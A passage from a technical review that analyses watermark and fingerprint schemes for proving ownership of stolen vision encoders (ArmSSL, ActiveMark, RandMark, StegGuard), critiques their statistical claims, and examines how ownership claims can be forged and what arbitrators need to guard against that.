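The ImageNet rows are much stronger evidence than the CIFAR-10 rows. Accuracy on house numbers rose by almost 30 points, so the encoder must have changed considerably, yet the watermark was still easy to detect. The CIFAR-10 encoders hardly improved. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 encoder to 98% accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 78% here, which suggests the training in these rows was rather gentle.

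Jiang and colleagues assumed that a thief offering a stolen encoder as a service had part of the original training data. After fine-tuning, the p-values were 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for CIFAR-10 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for Imagenette, but the paper doesn't give the loss or the number of epochs. It's therefore unclear whether the watermark would survive contrastive training on new images, which erased the evidence in the density test.

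ArmSSL also compares its watermark with the rotation watermark of Dziedzic and colleagues. Fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 images removed the rotation watermark, whose p-value rose to 1.00, while ArmSSL's stayed below 10⁻¹¹. The rotation watermark also lowered accuracy by 14.9 points, compared with 1.3 for ArmSSL. This comparison covers only thieves who have the weights, whereas Dziedzic and colleagues designed their watermark to detect theft by extraction.

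Pruning removed the watermark only when it also seriously damaged the encoder. The test still worked on downstream classifiers with 85% of the weights removed, although the p-value for one traffic-sign classifier had risen to 0.0098. When Jiang and colleagues pruned the encoder itself by 85%, the test failed, but accuracy had dropped to 41% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on Imagenette.

Three further experiments gave the thief inside knowledge. A thief who knew the trigger tried to cover the watermark with another one, and a thief who knew the method and the images, but not the trigger, tried to make the encoder unlearn the watermark. Both failed, and the p-values stayed at about 10⁻¹⁰ or below. A thief who knew everything removed the watermark on traffic signs and house numbers, though accuracy fell by about 20 points, and brought the p-values close to 0.05 on other tasks. Jiang and colleagues consider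 such a thief extremely unlikely. That may be true at first, but an owner who reveals the trigger and images to prove a case can't rely on their secrecy afterwards.

### Extraction and newer detectors

Jiang and colleagues did not test extraction. Their stolen models are all direct, fine-tuned or pruned copies of the owner's weights.

ArmSSL's watermark would probably not survive extraction, and its reference loss makes survival even less likely. This loss trains the watermarked encoder to give the same embeddings as the original on normal images, and a thief who queries with normal images collects only those embeddings. A surrogate trained on them should resemble a copy of the unmarked encoder. Unlike SSLGuard, ArmSSL doesn't simulate extraction during training, and the owner fixes its trigger in advance.

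Later work in 2026 shows both a use for the cluster and new ways to detect hidden triggers. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ArmSSL, uses the cluster as evidence. It considers a dataset owner who can add marked images to a public dataset but can't control how anyone trains on it. Several known backdoor attacks make triggered images cluster even when they rarely produce the attacker's intended label, so the density of the cluster can show that someone used the data. An encoder's owner controls the training and can hide the cluster instead of relying on it.

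ArmSSL's alignment loss was inspired by DRUPE, a backdoor attack that uses the sliced Wasserstein distance to hide triggered images among ordinary ones. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that can find DRUPE. It generates a picture from an image's embedding and checks whether the picture shows the same kind of thing as the original image. On DRUPE, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.81, compared with 0.47 for DECREE. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 when half the images carry a trigger. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea and flags images on which the suspect encoder disagrees with other, trusted encoders.

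Both papers test backdoor attacks rather than watermarks, so neither reports results for ArmSSL. But ArmSSL's pair loss creates the mismatch that these methods look for, because it gives a dog photo with the trigger an embedding unlike that of the same photo without it. Spreading the embeddings out doesn't remove this mismatch, which the ownership test depends on. A thief could use such a detector to recognise the owner's test queries and refuse to answer them. That would be harder if the owner mixed the queries with many ordinary ones, as Lv and colleagues recommend for SSL-WM. When only 1% of the images carried a trigger, DEFUSE worked well against just one of the attacks.

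## Watermarks with calculated error rates: ActiveMark and RandMark

An encoder unrelated to the owner's should reproduce a secret string of random bits no better than coin tosses would, and the odds for coin tosses are easy to calculate. ActiveMark (Chistyakova and Pautov, October 2025) uses this idea. Five months later, *RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) proposed a second scheme that adds random noise. Both schemes are meant for large general-purpose vision encoders, and the experiments use CLIP and DINOv2. The calculation is correct for coin tosses, but it's much less clear that it applies to the bits an unrelated encoder produces.

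### Writing a message into the activations

CLIP and DINOv2 are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass them through a stack of blocks. Each block updates a large set of activations. ActiveMark divides the stack into a front part and a back part at a chosen block. The owner draws a random 32-bit message for each of 1,000 ImageNet images and sets up the following chain:

1. The front part processes the image as usual.
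2. A small network, the writer, takes one channel of the resulting activations together with the message, and produces a replacement for that channel.
3. The back part turns the altered activations into an embedding.
4. Another small network, the decoder, turns the embedding into 32 numbers, which the owner rounds to 0 or 1.

The owner freezes the front part and trains the writer, the back part and the decoder together. The loss is

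$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert q(x)-\tilde q(x)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\lVert m-m'\rVert_1$$

where *q*(*x*) and *q̃*(*x*) are the original and the watermarked encoder's representations of the image, *m* is the message that went in, and *m*′ is the message that came out. The first term keeps the encoder useful, the second penalises wrong bits, and λ sets the balance. Marking took 35 minutes on one A100 processor, and a test takes four.

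To test a suspect encoder, the tester replaces the owner's encoder with it and runs the same chain. An image passes if at most τ bits are wrong, and the detection rate is the share of images that pass. The tester writes the messages in again for every test, so the encoder doesn't store them. A correct reading means that the suspect encoder preserves the writer's signal in its output in a form the decoder can read.

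### Choosing the block

Chistyakova and Pautov chose the block by looking for massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest. They ran 100 photographs through each encoder and averaged the five largest activations in every block. The averages jump at block 12 in CLIP and at block 18 in DINOv2. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) places the jump in a large CLIP model at layers 11 and 12. Since these values strongly influence all later blocks, a message written where they first appear might have a similar influence.

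To check this, they marked CLIP at various blocks and then fine-tuned it to segment images, which means labelling every pixel. Some of the results were:

| Last frozen block | Images read perfectly | Average wrong bits out of 32 | At most 4 wrong bits after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 15.96 | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 11.26 | 0% |
| 12 | 93.8% | 0.14 | 98.3% |
| 13 | 96.0% | 0.61 | 98.0% |
| 14 | 48.3% | 1.77 | 61.0% |
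| 22 | 93.1% | 0.15 | 86.4% |
| 24 | 0% | 15.91 | 0% |

Block 12 is a sensible choice whatever the reason for the sudden improvement there. The improvement fits the hypothesis, but two observations make that explanation less certain. Block 14 also comes after the jump but does far worse than its neighbours. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that the massive values in CLIP and DINOv2 sit in different patches from one image to the next, whereas ActiveMark always overwrites the same channel, so the message may not travel with those values at all.

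### What RandMark's noise adds

RandMark reads each secret image several times. The owner adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image for each of *K* readings, and trains the writer, the decoder and the entire vision encoder so that the message comes through every time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert f(x)-\tilde f(x)\rVert_2 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert m-m'_j\rVert_2$$

Here *f* and *f̃* are the original and the watermarked encoder, and *m*′<sub>j</sub> is the message read from noisy copy *j*. An image passes if the average number of wrong bits is at most τ. If the messages from four noisy copies have 3, 5, 4 and 8 wrong bits, the average is 5, and the image just passes at τ = 5. Training with noise should make the message independent of the exact pixels, and averaging makes the result less sensitive to one bad reading.

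The repeated readings also allow a second comparison. Noise that garbles a bit in the owner's encoder should tend to garble it in a copy too, but not in an unrelated encoder. Chistyakova and Pautov measure this with the covariance of the two encoders' decoded messages:

$$\Delta = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{Var}(m'_f)+\mathrm{Var}(m'_g)-\mathrm{Var}(m'_f-m'_g)\big]$$

It was close to zero for independent encoders and positive for copies. They treat it as supporting evidence and base the verdict on the detection rate.

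RandMark may also need less access than ActiveMark, whose tester must change the suspect's activations. In RandMark's formula for reading a message, the writer is applied to the image before the encoder receives it, so access to a service that returns embeddings would be enough. But this formula contradicts the formal definition, in which the writer's output has the size of an embedding rather than an image. Neither scheme works through a downstream classifier, because the decoder needs the embedding.

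### The binomial calculation

Suppose that an independent encoder gets each of *n* bits right with probability *r*. The probability that an image passes with at most τ wrong bits is then

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{j=0}^{\tau}\binom{n}{j}(1-r)^{j}\,r^{\,n-j}$$

With 32 bits and *r* = 1/2, all 4,294,967,296 possible readings are equally likely. Of these, 1,149,017 have six or fewer wrong bits, so the chance of 26 or more matches is about 0.00027. The two schemes allow up to five wrong bits, which lowers the chance to about 0.00006. Chistyakova and Pautov say they assume *r* is the same for every bit, but they don't mention that the formula also requires the bits to be independent.

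This is the probability for one image, but the verdict depends on 1,000 images. For the full test, Chistyakova and Pautov estimate *r* for each image from a sample of independent encoders. They replace each estimate with an upper confidence limit, the highest value that the sample doesn't rule out. They then compute the probability that more than 600 images pass, treating the images as independent. They do the reverse for copies. They report a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ that an independent encoder passes on more than 600 images, and at most 10⁻⁶ that a copy passes on fewer than 750.

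One reason not to rely on these figures is that the calculation uses *r*, the probability that a bit matches, as if it were the probability that an image passes. If each bit has an even chance of matching, independently of the others, this makes the estimate for false accusations very cautious, because it uses 1/2 instead of 0.00006 as the chance that an image passes. The estimate for missed copies can be far too optimistic. If a fine-tuned copy matches each bit independently with probability 80%, only 36% of its images pass, but the calculation assumes that 80% do.

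The sample of encoders is a bigger problem. The papers give its size as 1,000 but name only two independent encoders in their experiments. The figure may be a mistake, since 1,000 is also the number of images. With two encoders that each get half the bits right, the same confidence limit would allow *r* to be as high as 0.82, even if all 64 bits per image counted as independent. The bound on false accusations would then be close to 1. The RandMark paper also repeats every number in this calculation, although its scheme is different.

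Chistyakova and Pautov give another derivation for RandMark that needs only one encoder's observed detection rate. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far the true average pass probability can be from the observed rate, and a Chernoff bound to limit the chance of an extreme count. If an independent encoder passes on none of the 1,000 images, the formula gives a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ that it would pass on more than 600, with 95% confidence. Like the tiny p-values of other schemes, this figure accounts for variation between images but not between encoders. By the bound for clean records, testing two encoders and flagging neither is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 78%.

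### When an innocent encoder behaves like a coin

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which a binomial p-value is exact: the message must be uniformly random, and the suspect's output must be independent of it. The p-value is then exact even if the output bits are biased or correlated. For example, a decoder trained on one encoder might well produce nonsense when it reads another, perhaps 32 ones for every image. The number of those bits that match a random message would still have the same distribution as the number of heads in 32 fair coin tosses.

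ActiveMark and RandMark satisfy the first condition, because the owner draws the messages at random. They don't guarantee the second, because the tester feeds the message into the suspect. If an innocent encoder lets some of the writer's signal through, *r* rises above 1/2 and the pass probability climbs quickly:

| Probability that a bit matches | 26 or more of 32 match | 27 or more of 32 match |
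|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00027 | 0.00006 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Correlation between bits can also make a false match more likely, even when each bit matches exactly half the time. As an extreme example, suppose the bits come in eight groups of four, and each group is either all right or all wrong. An encoder then needs at least seven of the eight groups to be right to reach 26 matches. The probability of this is 9/256, or 0.035, which is about 130 times the binomial probability.

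The CLIP results suggest that errors clump. At block 13, an average of 0.61 bits per image were wrong. If bits failed independently at that rate, about 54% of images would have no errors, but 96% had none. The remaining 4% must have averaged about 15 wrong bits, which is no better than guessing. These readings come from the watermarked encoder, so they don't measure how innocent encoders behave, but they give reason to doubt that bits are independent.

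Watermarks for generated images have had the same problem, and researchers could measure it there. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, trained a network to read 48-bit messages from pictures. On pictures without a watermark, one of its bits came out as 1 about 95% of the time. They applied a correction called whitening, which removes average biases and correlations, then tested ten random keys on 1.4 million ordinary photographs. The observed false positive rate closely followed the binomial formula, although some bias remained. Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, examined three such decoders without the correction. The calculated rates were accurate for random keys, but with the worst possible key, a claimed rate of one in a million was really about one in a hundred.

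An encoder's owner can't easily copy this method because each innocent test case is a separately trained encoder, whereas an image watermark can be tested on millions of innocent photographs. Whitening the decoder on many images from one innocent encoder wouldn't correct the decoder's behaviour on another.

An unmarked copy of the original is probably the innocent encoder most likely to carry the watermark signal. Anyone can download DINOv2, and ActiveMark leaves the front part of the network unchanged. Chistyakova and Pautov define fine-tuned versions of the unmarked original as independent but report no tests of one. An owner who released an unmarked version before the marked one would need results from such a test before accusing anyone.

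### Detection rates after fine-tuning and pruning

In the main experiments, the owner's encoder was DINOv2. Chistyakova and Pautov fine-tuned all its layers for ten epochs on one of three tasks, presumably with the usual loss for each: sorting 18,175 product photographs into nine categories, recognising 37 breeds of cats and dogs, or segmenting 7,118 pictures of food. They also pruned the smallest 20% or 40% of the weights. The share of secret images that passed was:

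| Suspect encoder | ActiveMark | RandMark |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on products, constant learning rate | 1.000 | 0.870 (schedule not stated) |
| Fine-tuned on products, cosine schedule | 0.998 | – |
| Fine-tuned on pets, linear schedule | 0.842 | – |
| Fine-tuned on food segmentation | 0.990 | 0.750 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40% of weights pruned | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Independent: DINOv2 with registers | 0.000 | 0.000 |
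| Independent: CLIP | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The gap between copies and independent encoders is wide. DINOv2 with registers (a variant with a few extra input tokens) is a more demanding control than CLIP because it belongs to the same family as the owner's encoder. But two controls are very few when a test takes four minutes. Running ActiveMark on 59 published encoders would take about four hours, and if it flagged none of them as copies, that would support a false positive rate below 5%.

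The table also undermines the calculated rate of missed copies. A copy is supposed to fall below the threshold of 0.75 (750 images in 1,000) only one time in a million, but ActiveMark's detection rate after 40% pruning was 0.495. RandMark's rate after food segmentation was exactly at the threshold. These comparisons assume that the table allows five wrong bits, as the calculation does.

RandMark did better than ActiveMark under heavy pruning and worse after fine-tuning, so the noise doesn't seem to be a clear improvement. Chistyakova and Pautov don't compare the two schemes. They also fine-tuned a CLIP encoder marked with RandMark for segmentation. Its segmentation score rose from 0.32 to 0.55 between the first and fifth epochs, and its watermark score was still 0.97 at the end.

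Ten epochs on these datasets is fairly light training. Even on the product photographs, it comes to only about 182,000 image presentations, whereas the fine-tuning that hid the SVHN surrogate from the density test used somewhere between 500,000 and 1.25 million. The detection rates are good evidence that the mark survives when a customer adapts a licensed encoder to a small task, but weaker evidence that it survives when a thief keeps training to remove it.

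### Surrogates and StegGuard

Chistyakova and Pautov count distillation, in which a new network learns from the original's outputs, as one way to copy a model. RandMark's threat model also includes extraction. Neither paper reports a test on a surrogate encoder. ActiveMark would probably fail such a test, because extraction trains the surrogate to match the original's final embeddings, not its activations at block 18. A surrogate with a different architecture might not have a block 18. RandMark is more likely to pass if its message does enter through the image.

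*StegGuard* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an older scheme, suggests that this can work. It leaves the owner's encoder unchanged and trains one network to hide a random 64-bit secret in an image and another to read it from the encoder's embedding, so the test needs only embeddings. With three owners' encoders, between 10% and 18% of the bits were wrong, compared with about 50% for independent encoders, including some that differed from the owner's only in a setting such as batch size. The secret could still be read from the embeddings of surrogates with other architectures. In a test of 20 stolen and 20 independent encoders, the typical p-values were 10⁻⁸ or lower for surrogates and 0.89 or higher for independent encoders. Clearing 20 encoders is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 14%, by the bound for clean records. The signal also survived when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned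 all the encoder's weights on traffic signs, using a loss they don't name. The error rate rose until about 80 epochs and then levelled off below that of independent encoders. However, they tested shuffling on only 5% of each embedding, and a thief could shuffle all of it.

StegGuard also makes the concern about unmarked originals more concrete, because it sends messages through an unaltered encoder. ActiveMark trains the back part of the encoder, but some of its signal might get through without that training.

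TwinMark, by Karim and colleagues, trains the owner's network so that the signs of certain averages of its embeddings over a fixed set of ordinary images encode a 64-bit message. The tester submits those images to the suspect unchanged, without feeding in the message. In ten repetitions on CIFAR-100, the test detected every new network that had learned to match the owner's embeddings. The work mostly concerns classifiers trained with labels, and a thief can evade the test by rotating the embeddings. But TwinMark has a binomial test whose conditions the design is meant to satisfy and results on copies with new weights, both of which ActiveMark and RandMark lack.

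## Forged ownership claims and what an arbitrator must require

The false accusations discussed so far were honest mistakes. An accuser can also lie, for instance to drive a competitor out of the market. A low false positive rate offers little protection against this, because it measures how often a test wrongly indicates theft when the accuser follows the rules. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 16 ownership schemes and tried to forge claims against six of them, succeeding each time.

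### Evidence that fits every model

An honest owner looks for images on which their own model and its copies behave unusually and other models don't. A liar can look for images on which all models behave that way. Adversarial examples serve this purpose. They are images with small alterations that make a model misclassify them, and the same alterations often fool other models trained for the same task. The forgery works as follows:

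1. The accuser trains a model on data like the competitor's, along with several practice models.
2. The accuser alters 100 ordinary images until these models give them the wrong labels that the accuser wants.
3. The accuser registers the images and labels as a watermark, with a date.
4. When a competitor later releases a model that gives the same wrong labels, the accuser presents the registration as proof of theft.

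The accuser never needs to see the competitor's model. For an image *x* and a chosen wrong label *y*′, the second step looks for the altered image *x̂* that solves

$$\min_{\hat x}\; L\big(F_A(\hat x),y'\big)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L\big(F_k(\hat x),y'\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert \hat x-x\rVert_\infty\le 16$$

Here *L* is the classification loss, *F*<sub>A</sub> is the accuser's model and *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>K</sub> are the practice models. The condition limits how much each pixel value can change, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Liu and colleagues used ten practice models for CIFAR-10, eight for a ten-class subset of ImageNet and two for faces. Making the 100 images took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

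Two of the six schemes, by Adi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, are watermarks that train a model to mislabel secret images. A third is the entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues. *DAWN* (2019) describes a service that answers a small share of queries wrongly, so that a copy trained on the answers inherits the errors. A fingerprint by Lukas and colleagues leaves the model unchanged and relies on adversarial examples that fool only the owner's model and its copies. The sixth scheme is the original dataset inference for classifiers. An accuser can forge evidence for it by altering the supposedly private images so that they lie further from the decision boundaries, an effect that carries over to the competitor's model.

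The table shows the percentage of forged images on which an innocent model gave the accuser's label. For dataset inference, it shows an effect size rescaled to 0–100. The CIFAR-10 suspect differed from the accuser's model in architecture and training images. The other suspect was Amazon's Rekognition service, which recognises facial features. The strict threshold is the lowest score of a real copy, and the normal threshold is halfway between that score and the highest score of an innocent model.

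| Scheme | CIFAR-10: forged score | Normal threshold | Strict threshold | Amazon: forged score | Normal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 94.3 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 | 42.4 |
| Entangled watermark | 69.3 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 2.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 94.3 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 55.5 |
| Wrong answers to queries | 69.3 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 |
| Lukas and colleagues | 94.3 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 68.4 | 28.5 |
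| Dataset inference | 100 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 99.9 | 14.1 |

Every forged claim passed at the normal threshold. Liu and colleagues write that only the scheme by Li and colleagues resisted forgery at the strict threshold, but by their own figures the wrong-answer scheme also did in this CIFAR-10 setting. The accuser doesn't need a good model, since one with 75.0% accuracy was enough to claim a CIFAR-10 classifier with 86.3%.

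The dataset inference results on CIFAR-10 are less impressive than they look, because an innocent model scored 90, above both thresholds, even without forgery. The Amazon result is more informative because the score was 0.0 in the honest test and 99.9 in the forged one.

All these targets were classifiers, so the numbers don't apply directly to encoders. Later work found the same weakness elsewhere. *FIT-Print* (2025) forged claims against three fingerprinting methods, and *SWAP* (2025) considers the attack for soft prompts, which are learned inputs that adapt CLIP to a task.

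### Forging a trigger

The clearest example of a forged encoder watermark is an attack on the scheme by Wu and colleagues, which uses a trigger to make downstream classifiers mislabel images. Lv and colleagues took a ResNet-18 encoder with this watermark and used gradient descent to find a different patch with the same effect. The forged patch succeeded on 92.32% of images on average, compared with 89.01% for the real trigger, so an arbitrator who compared only these rates would side with the forger.

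Because the encoder carried the watermark, the search may have partly rediscovered what the owner planted. The search would probably succeed on an unmarked encoder too, since ordinary networks are also vulnerable to such patches, but Lv and colleagues don't report that test.

SSL-WM is harder to forge on a clean encoder, because a pattern that gives all images nearly the same embedding has to cover much of the image. An arbitrator could therefore limit the size of the trigger. But if a stolen encoder already carries SSL-WM, the thief could use the detector DECREE to recover a pattern close to the owner's trigger and present it as their own.

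To counter forged claims, Lv and colleagues suggest computing the trigger from the owner's name and a secret key with a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A forger who has found a patch that works as a trigger then can't produce a name and key that hash to it.

The forger can still try keys until a pattern happens to work. Lv and colleagues argue that a randomly chosen key would fail, which is probably true of a single key. But if each key had a 0.13% chance of passing, the rate the normal curve implies for SSL-WM's threshold, about 2,200 keys would give a 95% chance of at least one success. At 300 images per key, that is 660,000 queries, or $660 at the price Cong and colleagues assumed. The true chance per key is unknown, but the hash clearly needs a date as well, so that the forger can't try keys on an encoder that already exists.

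### Two watermarks in one encoder

A thief can also add a genuine watermark to a stolen encoder. Cong and colleagues tested this by running SSLGuard a second time with a new key. The new key had a watermark rate of 1.00 on the SimCLR and MoCo v2 encoders and 0.98 on the BYOL encoder, while the original key stayed at 1.00 on all three. They count this as a success, since the thief failed to remove the first watermark. But with two valid keys, the test doesn't show whose watermark was added first.

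Lv and colleagues point out that only the real owner can produce an encoder with a single watermark, since the thief's encoder contains both the owner's watermark and the thief's. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument for language models. It also considers a thief who subtracts their own watermark from the stolen model to create a fake "original". The owner's watermark would still be detectable in that fake.

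If the owner and the thief both made their SSLGuard keys honestly, an arbitrator could test each key on both parties' encoders. The owner's key should work on both encoders, but the thief's should work only on the thief's own, because SSLGuard trains each new key not to work on the encoder as it was before watermarking. This test fails if extraction removes the owner's watermark and the thief then marks the surrogate. It also fails if the thief can make a key that works on the owner's encoder, which is probably not difficult.

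### A decoder trained after the fact

An accuser may be able to claim an encoder they never modified, because SSLGuard's evidence depends on a decoder that the accuser supplies. The accuser could query a competitor's encoder with some ordinary images and 100 that contain a trigger, then train a decoder to produce the secret vector only for the images with the trigger.

A linear decoder shows why this should work. Each of its 256 outputs has 2,048 adjustable weights, one for each number in the embedding, so it can meet 2,048 conditions at once if the embeddings are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). The accuser uses 100 conditions to map the trigger images exactly to the secret vector, and the other 1,948 to map that many ordinary images to a vector at right angles to it. The competitor's encoder then has a watermark rate of 1.00, although it contains no watermark.

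This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Cong and colleagues tested mismatched keys, which all failed, but those keys came from honest training. The closest evidence comes from StegGuard, which reads messages through an unaltered encoder. ActiveMark and RandMark may have the same weakness, because the owner supplies the networks that write and read the message.

If the decoder has to be older than the suspect encoder, the forgery should fail against an encoder trained from scratch, whose embeddings will be arranged differently. But many developers start from a public encoder such as DINOv2. An accuser could train a decoder for DINOv2 today, register it, and later accuse anyone who releases a fine-tuned version. The registration date would be genuine, and the false signal might well survive light fine-tuning, as StegGuard's signal did.

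### The suspect's own data as "private" data

In dataset inference, the accuser supplies images instead of a key. An accuser who knows what a competitor trained on could call those images private and choose held-out images that the competitor never used. Even a perfect test would then correctly find that the competitor's encoder had trained on the "private" images. This is also an argument that has not been tested as an attack on encoders.

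The protocol by Dziedzic and colleagues offers more protection here than they claim for it:

1. The parties choose a trusted third party as arbitrator.
2. The arbitrator combines the owner's training and test images and splits them at random into a new training set and a private held-out set.
3. The test uses the whole held-out set and an equal number of training images.

The random split also defeats this false claim. If the competitor independently trained on the entire pool, both groups are training images for the competitor's encoder, so the test should find no difference. Altering the images beforehand doesn't help the accuser, since the alterations appear in both groups. Liu and colleagues conclude that an arbitrator can't repair dataset inference by generating the evidence, because the accuser can manipulate the training data in advance. That seems right for the classifier version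 they attacked, which takes its held-out images from a separate public source, but too pessimistic for a random split of one pool.

The third step stops the accuser from trying different sample sizes until one gives a significant result. Dziedzic and colleagues don't seem to have followed it strictly, since they tested 100,000 ImageNet training images but list only 50,000 test images.

The protection depends on the arbitrator drawing the split once, before the accuser trains. An accuser who could try 20 splits on an innocent encoder would have roughly a 64% chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.05. The accuser could also leak the training half after the split, for instance by posting it where competitors collect images. A competitor's encoder would then have trained on those images but not on the held-out ones, and no statistical test could show that the accuser had planted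 them.

### Commitments before release

The most useful precaution is a dated commitment. Before releasing the encoder, the owner hashes the key, trigger, decoder, data split and a copy of the encoder together with a random number, then sends the hash to a timestamp service. The hash reveals nothing about the files, but changing any of them later would produce a different hash. *MeMark* (2026) uses such a commitment for spiking neural networks, because a response to a watermark doesn't show when someone created the evidence.

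*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) sets stricter rules for networks that process graphs. The owner must also commit to the decision threshold, the method for calibrating it, and any rule for combining several keys. If two parties pass with valid commitments, the outcome is inconclusive, even if one commitment is older. DAWN's rule instead favours whoever published first.

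For encoders the stricter rule seems better, since an accuser with a decoder for DINOv2 could easily have the earlier date. But under that rule, a forger with a valid commitment can leave an honest owner's case undecided.

Without a timestamp, an accuser can query the suspect model first and then create evidence that fits only that model. Timestamping takes almost no computation, but the owner has to do it before release and rely on an outside service. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp.

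Commitments also hide how many keys someone has registered. An accuser could register thousands and reveal only the one that works. The arbitrator should either allow only one key per encoder or tighten the threshold according to the number of keys, all of which the accuser must disclose.

### Keys drawn by someone else

An accuser can't design a fraudulent key if someone else chooses it. In *OVLA* (2023), a trusted authority issues each user's secret key, and *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) ties the watermark to the owner's cryptographic signature. An authority could draw the trigger for SSL-WM, and probably for ArmSSL. This would not work for SSLGuard, because training determines both the trigger and the decoder. The authority could draw only the secret vector, and a decoder built after the fact works with any secret vector.

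The authority has to handle every encoder before release, even though few will ever be disputed. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a central notary that issues keys containing a timestamp, but warns that attackers could overwhelm the notary with requests.

### Control encoders

Liu and colleagues also suggest that the arbitrator train several independent models and reject a claim if the test flags all of them as stolen. That rule is too lenient. If a forged claim's test flags 90% of independent models, it will flag all five in a set of five only 59% of the time, so 41% of such forgeries will get through. Rejecting the claim when the test flags any of the five would stop nearly all of them. But if an honest claimant's test has a false positive rate of 5%, this stricter rule would also reject 23% of honest claims.

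An arbitrator needs both a date for the evidence and tests on control encoders, because the controls can't expose evidence made for one particular model and the date can't expose evidence that fits every model. If the suspect model started from a public encoder such as DINOv2, the most important control is the unmodified version of that encoder, because testing it would expose a decoder trained on the original.

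Published encoders are inexpensive controls, but an accuser can download them too and make sure the forged key doesn't respond to them. The arbitrator must therefore keep some controls secret, which probably means training them. Repeated claims could gradually reveal how even the secret controls behave, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or making them more expensive.

An innocent developer can protect their own model with adversarial training, but this takes 3 to 30 times as long as normal training and can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. The success rate of the forged images fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the normal threshold of 29.0% for the watermark by Adi and colleagues.

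### An arbitrator who sees the private data

Szyller and colleagues object that revealing enough images for a reliable test harms the owner's privacy. For an owner such as a hospital, the harm from giving the arbitrator full access to patients' scans could outweigh the benefit of winning the dispute.

Technical measures can reduce the exposure. DAWN suggests running the arbitrator's software on trusted hardware that keeps the inputs confidential. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* proposes secure multi-party computation, in which the parties jointly compute a result without showing one another their inputs. Either method could hide the images from the arbitrator, but the arbitrator would still need outside evidence, such as purchase records, to establish that the images belonged to the accuser.
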